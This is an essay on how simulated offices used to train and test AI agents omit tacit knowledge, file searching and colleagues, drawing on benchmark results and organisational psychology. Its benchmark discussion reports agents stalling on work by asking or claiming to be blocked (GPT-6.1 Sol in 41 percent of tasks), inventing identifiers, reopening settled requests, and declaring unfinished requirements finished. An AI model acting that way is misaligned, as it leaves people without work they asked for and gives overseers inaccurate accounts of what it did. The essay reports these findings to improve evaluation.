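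### Learning what nobody stated

The best reply is that machine learning doesn't need anyone to state the rule. In 2014, the economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating work that people can do but can't explain. A traditional programmer has to write down the steps, and can't if nobody knows them. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes two ways around the paradox that Autor considered. Engineers can control the environment so that the machine needs less judgment, as Amazon did for its Kiva warehouse robots, or they can let a machine learn from examples. Autor doubted that either would go as far as enthusiasts hoped.

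Language models have since learned a great deal by the second route. They write idiomatic English and judge whether an email sounds curt, although no one has written out complete rules for either. Surgeons, too, learned through practice most of what they failed to tell Sullivan and colleagues. An agent that practises in a good simulation could learn the same way. If interrupting the director over trivia makes the rest of the morning go badly, and the score reflects that, reinforcement learning can teach the agent not to interrupt, even if the builder never writes down that rule. This might even work better than interviews, which miss so much.

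Work records also contain some of what experts don't say. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University, compares three versions of an agent on 177 questions from the fields of 20 practitioners. The plain model scored 70.63. A version that could search the practitioners' raw files scored 79.75, and one given rules, exceptions and procedures that the platform had extracted from files and interviews scored 89.58. Nearly half of the total gain came from ordinary work records. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the interviews from that of organising the material better, so the rest of the gain may owe as much to the organisation as to the interviews.

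An agent can learn tacit knowledge where the simulation contains its consequences, but in several common situations it does not. The consequence may come too late. An assistant who seats two feuding managers together may not hear about it for a week, long after a simulated episode would have reset. The situation may also be too rare. An exception that arises once in 5,000 tasks would appear about nine times in the 43,300 task instances that Jeong and Yoon used for training, and only if whatever generated the tasks included it at all.

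The simulated consequence can also be wrong. Suppose a director hates calls on Friday afternoons, but nobody told the simulation's builder. The language model playing the director will accept one, and the agent will learn that such calls are fine. More training then reinforces the mistake. Using a better model to play the director does not solve this if the fact isn't written down anywhere. A model that does a job well may also simulate it badly. GPT-5.2 was the best agent Hu and colleagues tested, but it produced the worst simulated environments.

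### Getting experts to say more

Builders who can't rely on consequences have to find experts' unstated knowledge themselves. One way is the critical-incident interview, in which the interviewer takes an expert back through one difficult occasion and asks what they noticed, what else they considered and what would have changed their mind. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a simplified set of interviews for people with no training in psychology. The set starts with a diagram of the task, then uses questions to bring out examples, and ends with a detailed discussion of one simulated incident. Militello also used real incidents to train paediatricians to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and reports that the training improved recognition and patient outcomes.

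Such interviews are expensive. Sullivan and colleagues say the work usually takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise. At $50 an hour, 30 hours costs $1,500, near the top of the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for an entire task, although one analysis can serve many tasks. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends an analysis that typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. The method also depends on memory. People remember crises but may never mention a precaution that has always worked, and they may make their reasons sound neater afterwards.

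Observation is a good way to find those precautions, such as checking who is copied in before replying to an email. But it takes days of an analyst's time and requires access to confidential work, and people may behave differently when watched. It also misses decisions that produce no visible action. For example, an observer can't distinguish an assistant who decides not to forward a message from one who hasn't read it.

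Recorded work is cheaper per item because it already exists, though someone has to license it and remove the names. There is also more of it than any interviewer could collect. The Kupas platform drew 23,024 records of individual experience from 1,576 files. But according to the report on the platform, intermediate decisions often go unrecorded, the record of a success may omit the conditions that made it work, and people may pass on serious but rare failures only in conversation.

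Adding a second expert means paying another fee and spending time settling disagreements, which can affect scores. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) swapped the environments that two experts had built for the same task, and pass rates changed by 6.6 points on average. Two people in the same job may also share the same habits and omit the same things, so someone in a different role is often more useful. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* breaks one spinal operation into 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 sub-steps, while anaesthetists shared only five with either group. For an administrative assistant's job, the most useful second expert might be the receptionist or the director.

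There is some evidence that looking for this knowledge improves training. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six surgeons separately about the cricothyrotomy, merged their accounts and randomly assigned 26 trainees to lessons based on the result or to the usual lessons. Trainees given the new lessons scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, and the others scored 15.14. But the test's checklist came from the same interviews as the lessons, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the new lessons. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that earlier studies of such teaching had also failed to separate the effect of better content from that of better lesson design. The interviews probably helped, but by less than the difference in scores.

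### When to take a problem to the boss

If an interviewer asks a company commander in the US Army when to take a problem to the battalion commander, the answer will probably be something like "when I can't handle it myself". That is true but too vague to build an exercise from.

Hedlund and colleagues reproduce a much fuller account from one officer, whose battalion commander was a micromanager. The officer visited headquarters twice a day to coordinate with the staff, but had taken a problem to the commander only twice. One was a lieutenant's marital trouble, and the officer got advice and soon left. The other was a gang among the soldiers. The officer reported it as soon as the news came in, and the two of them went together to the brigade commander. A fellow company commander who was always bringing up routine matters lost the post after 12 months. Another, who looked for chances to brief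 the battalion commander, was asked many questions about details.

According to the account, an officer should settle routine matters with the staff and keep away from the commander, but report a serious threat immediately. An interviewer should ask how the officer knew the gang was serious enough, whether a theft would have been, and whether the officer would do the same under a different boss. The last answer determines whether the rule belongs in every simulated office or only in those with this kind of manager.

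A simulation of the rule needs a manager who remembers earlier interruptions, so it has to run for several days without a reset. It also needs a mix of problems, perhaps a late stationery order, a colleague's request for leave and signs that a supplier is paying bribes. The rubric should deduct marks if the agent bothers the manager about stationery, and many more if it keeps quiet about the bribes.

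Hedlund and colleagues define tacit knowledge partly by its relevance to a person's own goals, and this officer's goal was to be left alone. An agent trained on the whole rule would learn to withhold most things from its manager, who may not want that. The builder should ask the manager about this before writing the rubric.

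## Comparing the supplied materials with what an employee faces

When a director asks an administrative assistant for "the figures from last year's conference", the assistant has to find the folder, notice that it holds three versions of the budget, and perhaps get permission to open one of them. In a simulated workplace, the same request often comes with the right spreadsheet attached, so the simulation's builder has already done part of the job.

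Builders commonly supply the files for a task. GDPval's tasks come with about two reference files on average. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* that supplying the files spares agents the work of searching and filtering. A builder may also supply the history, remove the limits on access, or tell the agent that there is a task, which an employee may have to discover from an inbox.

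### Nine files or 775

WorkWorlds, which Hua and Lian released in September 2026, measures the effect of having someone choose the agent's files. They first reconstructed a company, called PharmaCo, from de-identified records donated by a real drug company, and then built the tasks. Each run fixes the version of the company's records, the date, and the employee's seat, meaning a job and its permissions. The seat and date determine what the agent can see and change.

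Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. Each expert also picked a set of files for every task, as benchmark builders usually do. The median set had nine files. An employee in the same position could see hundreds of files, and 775 in two of the six positions.

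Three agents, running Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted each of the eight tasks eight times, for a total of 192 runs. Four of the eight attempts used everything the employee could see, and two used each expert's files. For each task, the request, the rubric and the computing budget stayed the same across runs.

| | Expert-picked files | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
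| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Needed evidence read | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed once the evidence was read | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The agents scored lower in the full workspace because they more often missed the evidence. The raw counts show that this accounts for the whole gap. In the full workspace, the logs settle whether the agent read the evidence for a criterion in 842 cases. It did in 614 of them and passed 517. In the other 228 it passed only 53. Suppose the agents had kept those two pass rates but found the evidence as often as they did with picked files, in 767 cases out of 848. Their overall pass rate would have been

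(767/848) × (517/614) + (81/848) × (53/228) = 78.4 percent.

With the picked files, the agents actually passed 76.9 percent before statistical adjustment. The calculation assumes that agents would do as well on the criteria whose evidence they missed as on the others. Those criteria might be harder, but the nearly equal pass rates in the table's third row suggest they aren't much harder.

The effect varied widely by task. On the supplier audit, expert-picked files raised the pass rate from 59.4 to 86.5 percent. On a task called validation defence, they lowered it from 78.7 to 65.7 percent, although agents found the evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to make sense of the evidence. Experts also made more obvious omissions. For example, one expert's first selection for another task lacked a document that all 14 criteria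 depended on, but a check caught it before the runs.

Picking the files also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points in the full workspace to 7.7. A buyer who saw only the second result would underestimate the advantage of Claude Opus 5, which was better at finding files.

Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed scores by an average of 6.6 points, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. Some of that change must be chance, because the largest difference, 13.3 points, was on the shelf-life task, for which both experts had picked the same seven files. The experts' choices probably matter, but by less than 6.6 points.

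Eight tasks from one company are a small sample. The 95 percent interval for the 8.7-point drop runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large. Leaving out any one task still gives a drop of between 6.4 and 11.8 points, so no single task produced the result. The experts picked only about 1 percent of the available files, and a larger selection might give a different result. PharmaCo's files did not change during each run, whereas in a real office a colleague may replace a document while someone else is reading it.

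### Old versions and restricted records

A tidy folder of supplied files leaves out the old versions and the links between files that an employee has to sort through. Tang and colleagues assembled the files of five workers, 20,476 in all, and wrote 388 tasks that depend on how the files relate to one another. An agent that misses these relationships might write a plausible summary from an obsolete version. In May 2026 the best agent scored about 60 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for people working with AI tools. Tracing which file came from which was one of the agents' main weaknesses.

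A builder who assembles a folder knowing how events turned out can also include something the employee could not have seen at the time. WorkWorlds guards against this. In a sample company that Hua and Lian published, a quality employee cannot open an approval record until it takes effect.

Employees learn where files are kept on a shared drive, but most agents start each task without that knowledge. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that searching for files took about 43 percent of agents' turns in recorded benchmark runs. In its own tests, 42 percent of directory listings repeated one from another session. A simulation that resets after every task gives an agent no reason to keep notes on where files are.

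### Requests without the details

An agent can have the right files and still lack the context. To test this, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42 percent of their original length on average. They cut directions to specific data within the files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting instructions. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled in particular to work out the context. Because they removed all three together, the result doesn't show how much each one mattered. Missing formatting instructions, for example, could lower a grade even if the model understood the problem.

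Turing, a company that sells training environments, built a narrower test called Calendar Gym. It copies Google Calendar's functions, including limits on seeing other people's calendars. In one scenario, the agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 89 percent of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier and 41 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary words. Agents took the first match without checking it, looked up the same thing repeatedly, or invented identifiers. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) repeats the comparison as roughly 90 percent and 40 percent.

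Newer models may do better than those Turing tested in February. But people rarely refer to calendars by their database identifiers, and an assistant who had worked with Bob for a month would probably know which calendar he meant. A builder who puts the identifier in the request gives the agent that knowledge.

### Finding out that there is a task

In all these tests, somebody tells the agent what to do. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the agent work out what needs doing. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, appeared in November 2026 and simulates six months at a company. The agent sees one employee's mail, chats, calendar, files and business systems on a given day, and has to list the tasks the employee still owes others. Most of what it reads requires no action, because somebody has already dealt with it or a colleague is responsible for it.

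The scoring program counts a task as found if the agent cites the message containing the request, and gives a missed task a score of zero. The agent then uses a separate session to carry out each task it found, and the program compares the resulting changes to emails, documents and records with the required outcome.

Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each on 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Average scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, and models of different strength tended to fail at different stages:

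- Weak models missed the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked about 60 of the 120, which accounted for 65 percent of the credit it lost.
- Most middling models found the majority of tasks but often didn't carry them out. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and three others made the right kind of change, such as sending an email, for only 72 to 78 percent of the tasks they found.
- The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks per run. They lost most of their credit while doing the work, by getting the content wrong, stopping to ask a question or acting on the wrong record or person.

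GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't fit this pattern. It found 98.9 percent of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh because it stopped to ask or reported itself blocked in 41 percent of the tasks it attempted.

Across the 17 models, the quality of work on assigned tasks had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of tasks a model found for itself, but only 0.27 with precision, which falls when a model lists things that aren't its job. These figures are rough because there are so few models. They suggest that a score on assigned tasks is some guide to whether an agent will notice its work, but a poor guide to whether it will leave other people's work alone.

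The models raised 1,663 false alarms in 51 runs. About 60 percent were requests the employee had already answered, and 28 percent were requests addressed to a colleague. These mistakes don't lower the overall score, because the benchmark carries out only the listed tasks that match a real one. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it reopened 68 settled requests per run, which would soon annoy colleagues in a real office who received second answers.

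The way AutoBuddy-Bench scores clarifying questions is also open to dispute. The agent gets one attempt, so it fails the task if it stops to ask. GPT-6 Luna found two requests from the same person on the same day, one to send all unsent invoices of 1,500 or more and the other to send all unsent invoices that were overdue. It asked which rule applied, sent nothing and scored zero on both. The requests are compatible, so a good assistant would probably have carried out both. But an invoice is hard to take back, and a quick question takes little time if someone is there to answer.

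In AutoBuddy-Bench, the agent still finds each task in a written request. Chen and colleagues check that every request states what the correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients. An assistant in a real office might notice that the director's passport will expire before a trip, even though nobody asked them to check. Proactivity-Gym, a simulation described in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), comes closer to this kind of work. It runs for several simulated days, and some tasks require the agent to use messages and documents to infer a need that the user never stated.

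### Many tasks at once

An assistant usually has several pieces of work in progress. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) combined office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, into single sessions. Three agents completed 8.3, 16.7 and 25.0 percent of the tasks when a session had about 12, and 4.3, 8.7 and 14.1 percent when it had 46.

The researchers give four reasons for the decline: the agent's working memory fills up, information from one task gets into another, some tasks have to wait for others, and the agent must keep deciding what to do next. An instruction to "update the Q4 spreadsheet" becomes ambiguous when the agent is working on a sales report and an engineering report at the same time.

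All four are plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for them. The weakest agent completed one task out of 12 (8.3 percent) in the shorter session and two out of 46 (4.3 percent) in the longer one, so its completion rate fell even though it completed more tasks. Each session had a six-hour limit, which allowed 30 minutes per task for 12 tasks but less than eight minutes for 46. OSWorld's tasks were meant to stand alone, so joining them probably created few real dependencies. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports the fall from 16.7 to 8.7 percent as applying to all the agents, but those figures are for only one of the three.

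Jaye and colleagues' own system stores a record of each successful task and shows it to the agent when similar work comes up. Adding this feature raised the number of completed tasks from four of 46 (8.7 percent) to seven (15.2 percent). A model's apparent inability to handle a full workload may therefore come partly from the software around it.

### Why builders supply the files

Giving an agent exactly the files it needs lets the developer trace a wrong answer to the agent's analysis rather than to a failure to find the files. WorkWorlds supports this use of selected files, because agents that had read the evidence did about equally well in both conditions.

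Supplied files also make scoring fairer, because a builder can check nine files for a second defensible answer but can hardly check 775. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fair scoring is possible with a large archive if the questions are tightly restricted. Its questions draw on 9,664 real documents, but each has a single number as its answer, and all went through several rounds of filtering and a human check. That approach works for finding a figure in a financial report but not for writing a tactful reply to a client.

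In training, supplying files chosen for the task can help an agent that is still poor at searching, because it can't learn to analyse figures in a spreadsheet it never finds. A developer can start with only those files and mix in others later. The training environments in *GraphForge* (2026) already combine essential files with supporting files, plausible files that don't apply, and irrelevant ones.

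Some roles resemble the curated setting. If a manager will always attach the right documents, the score with preselected files is the one that matters. That score is misleading if a developer presents it as evidence about a role where the agent must find the documents itself.

### Scoring the same tasks twice

A reviewer can measure the difference by rerunning a sample of tasks with the full workspace and reporting both scores. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, allows a similar comparison because agents can take it with the whole archive or with the right documents supplied.

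1. Choose tasks from different parts of the job. More tasks are worth more than extra runs of the same ones. If tasks vary as much as they did in WorkWorlds, it would take about 32 instead of eight to halve the width of the interval.
2. Fix the employee's post and a date. Load everything that person could have opened on that date, including old versions and unrelated files, and nothing they couldn't.
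3. Ask an expert who did not pick the original files to confirm that the full workspace contains the evidence for every criterion.
4. Run the agent several times with each set of materials. Keep the request, rubric, tools and time limit the same, and log which files the agent reads.
5. Report both scores, the number of files in each set, and how often the agent read the evidence it needed.

If the score and the access to evidence both fall in the full workspace, the agent has trouble searching. An employer can have a person attach the files, and the developer can train the agent in fuller workspaces or give it better search tools. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 64.7 percent on the full Treasury archive with a system that offers both the original files and a searchable version of their contents. The best previously published result for that model was 56.4 percent. If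 the score falls but access doesn't, the extra material is probably confusing the agent. If the score rises, as it did for validation defence, the picked files probably lack something and the builder should repair the task.

The same approach works for the other things a simulation supplies. Evaluators can test whether the agent can manage without identifiers by replacing them with the words a colleague would use. They can test whether it can find its task by putting the request in an inbox among settled requests and other people's work, and counting false alarms as well as misses. They can test concurrent work by giving the agent several tasks together, with as much time per task as it had when it did them separately.

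## Checking for colleagues, authority and helping behaviour

An administrative assistant's colleagues answer emails, object to decisions and ask for favours, and much of the assistant's value lies in handling these interactions. Nobody in NVIDIA's simulated office ever does any of these things. The fourth check on a simulated workplace is to establish who else is in it, what those people can do, and what the agent owes them.

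### Contextual performance

The psychologist Daniel Katz argued in *The Motivational Basis of Organizational Behavior* (1964) that an organisation needs its members to join and stay, to carry out their assigned roles dependably, and to do useful things that no role prescribes. These include cooperating with colleagues, protecting the organisation from harm and suggesting improvements. Katz called an organisation that relied only on prescribed behaviour "a very fragile social system", because nobody can write down in advance everything that will need doing.

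Dennis Organ named this third group organisational citizenship behaviour. *Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (1988) divides it into five kinds:

- Altruism is helping a particular person, such as a colleague who is behind with their work.
- Courtesy is preventing problems for others, for instance by warning them before changing a shared calendar.
- Conscientiousness is going beyond the minimum in attendance, care and use of time.
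- Sportsmanship is putting up with small inconveniences without complaint.
- Civic virtue is taking part in the organisation's affairs, including speaking up about how it is run.

Walter Borman and Stephan Motowidlo proposed the term contextual performance in 1993, in *Expanding the Criterion Domain to Include Elements of Contextual Performance*. They contrasted it with task performance, the work that directly produces what the organisation makes or sells. Their categories are putting in extra effort, volunteering for work outside one's job, helping and cooperating, following rules even when it's inconvenient, and supporting the organisation's objectives. Following rules can help colleagues too, because someone who skips the sign-in sheet usually makes work for somebody else.

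### How supervisors weigh it

*Evidence That Task Performance Should Be Distinguished from Contextual Performance* (Motowidlo and Van Scotter, 1994) compared supervisors' ratings of 421 US Air Force mechanics on task performance, contextual performance and overall performance. Task and contextual performance each helped predict the overall rating, even after allowing for the other.

One weakness of ratings like these is that a supervisor who likes a mechanic may rate everything about them highly. Experiments can deal with this by varying the conduct while keeping the quality of the work the same. For *Dimensions That Make a Difference* (1994), Jon Werner had supervisors evaluate fictional secretaries and found that conduct outside their core duties influenced the ratings. Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues (2009) pooled 168 samples in *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational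 Citizenship Behaviors*. People who showed more of this behaviour received better ratings and more rewards, and units with more of it tended to be more productive and have more satisfied customers. The results for units are correlations, so they may arise partly because people are more helpful in units that are already doing well.

Many workers would not call this behaviour extra. In *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (1994), Elizabeth Morrison asked 317 clerical workers which of 20 citizenship behaviours they considered part of their job, and most of them counted 18. Workers were also more likely to do something if they saw it as part of the job. Organ later stopped requiring citizenship behaviour to be discretionary and unrewarded, which brought the concept close to Borman and Motowidlo's.

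The objection weakens the idea of a sharp line between the job and the extras, but it makes the omission of helping from simulated workplaces more serious. If clerical workers regard helping a colleague as part of their job, a task list without it is incomplete by their own account.

### What happens when workers stop

A work-to-rule is a form of industrial action in which workers do exactly what their contracts and rulebooks require and nothing else. It can disrupt an employer badly enough to be worth doing instead of a strike, and the workers keep drawing their pay. The disruption shows that the written duties leave out part of the job.

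James C. Scott gives two examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Parisian taxi drivers with a grievance would all start obeying every article of the traffic code, which brought traffic to a standstill. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy machinery maker, workers went back to the procedures its engineers had specified, knowing that these were slower and gave worse results than the methods they had worked out themselves.

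Work-to-rule shows that the written job description is incomplete, but not how much of the loss comes from withdrawn help. At Caterpillar the workers also withheld practical knowledge, and in most disputes workers choose the most awkward reading of each rule. An agent trained on a task list may produce some of the same effects without intending to, because it has never practised the things people withdraw when they work to rule.

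### Which organisational conditions benchmarks include

An agent can help colleagues or depend on them only if the simulation contains an organisation. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) checks how many benchmarks have one. It separates a task's technical difficulty from the difficulty created by the organisation around it. For example, an employee's official start date is usually trivial to work out, but after a merger the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict or be confidential.

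The table uses six dimensions from organisation theory on which a workplace can make a task harder. Its counts are for 522 prominent benchmarks, and the examples apply the dimensions to an assistant's job.

| Dimension | Example | Benchmarks claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Information structure | Only the receptionist knows which visitors have arrived | 66 |
| Environmental dynamism | The director's flight is cancelled while the assistant is arranging a meeting | 45 |
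| Incentive structure | Two departments want the same room | 44 |
| Temporal structure | A booking has to wait for approval but closes at noon | 34 |
| Authority structure | Spending above a limit needs the finance director's consent | 27 |
| Task interdependence | The agenda depends on reports that others are still writing | 19 |

A benchmark counted as prominent if it appeared in one of two public indices, if its paper received special recognition at a leading conference, or if at least two of five large AI laboratories reported results on it. Claude Opus 5.5 then read each benchmark's paper and coded every dimension at three levels: whether the paper mentioned it anywhere, claimed it as part of the tasks, environment or grader, or measured it separately in the results. Each code needed a supporting quotation from the paper.

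Sixty percent of the papers mention at least one dimension, but only 118 benchmarks (23 percent) claim any, and about half of those claim just one. Sixteen percent measure one. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index claim none of the six dimensions, because the agent in both works alone with the materials supplied.

The benchmarks presented as covering a dimension mostly represent it in one simple way. When information is a source of difficulty, the problem is usually that documents contradict each other. Only four benchmarks include knowledge held by colleagues, and only two include tacit knowledge. All 27 benchmarks with authority use formal authority, the right to decide that comes with a position or a contract, and 11 of them represent it as a written policy. None includes real authority, effective control based partly on knowing more than others do. For example, a director may have the formal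 right to decide whom to meet, but if the director always accepts an assistant's recommendation, the assistant has much of the real authority.

These counts need careful interpretation. The 522 include tests of mathematics, language and other subjects unrelated to offices, so not all of them should be expected to contain an organisation. The coding also relied on papers rather than the tasks themselves, so it would miss a feature that a benchmark's makers built but never described. Two of the four authors are at Copenhagen Business School, and the other two work at Mercor, which sells training data and stands to gain if buyers conclude that existing benchmarks leave a lot out. Even so, the low figures for GDPval and similar benchmarks are easy to confirm from their published designs.

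Of the 129 benchmarks from 2026, 42 (33 percent) claimed a dimension, compared with only one of the 49 from before 2023. In a second sample of 523 papers, chosen because they looked organisational or involved games, 77 percent claimed at least one dimension. Builders can therefore find examples outside the famous benchmarks. Even there, colleagues or other members of an organisation held the necessary knowledge in only 19 of the 272 benchmarks where information was a difficulty.

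None of the six dimensions covers helping. Barres and colleagues list "organizational conduct" among the outcomes a grader could check, by which they mean respecting other people's decisions, secrets and responsibilities. They add that an agent can reach the right answer while creating delays and unnecessary work for others. These faults describe a bad colleague well, but an agent could avoid them all without ever helping anyone.

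### Simulations with colleagues in them

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) was an early attempt to include colleagues. It imitates a small software company where the agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages its coworkers. In one task, the agent has to persuade a colleague to reduce a request. The best agent in the published results completed 30 percent of the tasks, but developers have since replaced those models, so the benchmark now matters mainly for its design.

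Two more recent simulations came out at the end of 2026. *SWE-CoWork*, released in November, puts a programming agent into an engineering organisation with 26 simulated colleagues, each with particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent receives a short handover note and has to find out the rest from colleagues and records, which may conflict. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different real codebase.

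The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests that checked whether the new code worked, but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the colleague responsible yet obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held, so finding the right person wasn't the main difficulty. When a colleague put off answering, agents failed to follow up. Most office workers have had to chase a busy colleague for an answer, and a simulation in which everyone replies immediately would not have revealed this weakness.

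Colleagues were only one of the obstacles. When the researchers gave two of the models all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of completed assignments did not change because the agents still made enough other mistakes to fail the assignments. Of the requirements the agents reported as finished, 31 percent failed their tests.

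*ORGWorld*, released in December, is closer to an assistant's job. Each of its 56 episodes is a nine-hour working day in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine responsibilities and a project that crosses departments, and new events keep arriving during the day. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. The agent solves a day only if it meets every required responsibility on time and does nothing the rules prohibit.

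Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6 percent), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20 percent. The best result is impressive under such a strict rule, and it makes any general claim that agents can't work with colleagues hard to defend. An employer would still want to know what went wrong on the other 17 days, because either a forgotten room booking or a prohibited payment would count as a failed day.

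Some jobs also involve taking instructions from several people. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MUSES-Bench, in which a single agent serves several users at once. Its tasks include choosing which instructions to accept, keeping information from users not entitled to it, and scheduling meetings. An assistant who works for two directors does all of these. But the benchmark sets the users' standing and access rights in advance, whereas a new assistant often has to learn whose wishes matter most.

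### Whether simulated people behave like people

A language model usually plays the colleagues, so the results depend on how well it imitates people. Two studies tested how well models imitate customers. Both used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a model normally plays the shopper or traveller, and replaced that model with real people who followed the same instructions.

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent always ran on GPT-4o and handled 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. The simulated customers were too polite. They used words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for people. They also asked roughly twice as many questions as people did.

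These differences affected the agent's success, though not always in the same direction. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. Part of this is probably chance, because five attempts measure difficulty only roughly, and some tasks will have looked harder or easier than they were.

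The causes of failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The agent was to blame in 48.9 percent of the simulated conversations and 24.5 percent of the real ones, while the customer was to blame in 40.0 percent and 62.2 percent. Real customers misread their instructions, left things out or did only part of what the agent asked. An agent trained with simulated partners gets less practice at noticing and repairing such mistakes, which is a large part of helping someone.

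Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered complete details at the start and rarely showed frustration. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote a short message in 1.0 percent of its turns, compared with 29.0 percent for people.

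The researchers found that a model's general capability was a poor guide to how realistically it played a customer. Instructions may help a little. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the errors by telling the model to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator a more realistic persona, some features of its behaviour became more like those of people, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

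Both studies used participants who were playing a role and had nothing at stake, and neither tested colleagues. There is reason to expect a larger gap for colleagues, because a customer appears once with one problem, while a colleague remembers last week, has their own work and may have reasons not to cooperate. Builders can simulate some of this, as *SWE-CoWork* does with colleagues who have limited knowledge and can put off an answer. But builders need people to help them check whether simulated colleagues delay, forget or take offence as real ones do.

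Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For a simulated office, employees in the relevant roles could play the director and the receptionist for a few dozen episodes.

### Using colleagues and helping them

An agent can be very good at getting help from colleagues without ever helping them. In *ORGWorld* and *SWE-CoWork*, colleagues hold information or complete subtasks that the agent needs for its own work, so it has to ask them, and the result affects its score. Helping a colleague may not benefit the agent's own assignment. In *ORGWorld*, an hour spent on an optional favour can't turn a failed day into a solved one, and it could make the agent miss a deadline.

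Some benchmarks come closer to scoring help. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 60 software tasks built by the data company Surge AI. Its rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, of which 182 concern what they call thought partnership, such as questioning a flawed assumption or pointing out a risk that the request didn't mention. Missing any one of 51 of these is enough to fail an attempt. Another 90 criteria give extra credit for going beyond the request, but they never affect whether an attempt passes. All of this help goes to the person who assigned the task, and nobody answers the agent while it works.

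*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores cooperation within a team. Between 3 and 20 agents with different abilities play a role-playing game together, for example gathering wood and ore so that one of them can craft a staff. The scoring traces which actions made later ones possible and calculates how much of the team's effort contributed to the result. An agent that carried supplies for another therefore gets credit that an individual score would miss. Help unrelated to the team's goal earns no credit.

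Agents can also help each other without being scored on it. In CORPGEN, Microsoft had several agents work as colleagues who communicated only through email and Teams. Some took on supporting roles without being programmed to. This is a fair reason to doubt that agents will help only if training rewards it. But the reported results measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much the agents helped or whether the help was useful.

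Other scoring rules discourage help. In the episode with Akira's leads, the agent would lose its reward if it sent John a courtesy email. In AutoBuddy-Bench, Chen and colleagues instruct the agent to leave out work that clearly belongs to someone else, and they make no exception for overwhelmed colleagues.

The published descriptions of these simulations mention no credit for any of the following, all of which a good administrative assistant might do in an ordinary month:

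- taking over some of an overloaded colleague's work without being asked
- teaching a newcomer to use the expenses system, so that they can manage alone next time
- telling another team about a problem that affects only that team
- passing on something useful that came up by chance, such as a supplier's remark that prices will rise in January
- suggesting a change to an office procedure that wastes everyone's time
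- settling an argument between two colleagues over a room
- accepting a worse slot for one's own meeting because somebody else's matters more

Some of these overlap with the duty to report a problem, which needs its own test. Most of them can't occur in a simulation like NVIDIA's, because nobody there is overloaded, new or arguing. A builder could add them with fairly little work to a simulation that has 15 or 26 colleagues.

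### Help that an agent may not need to give

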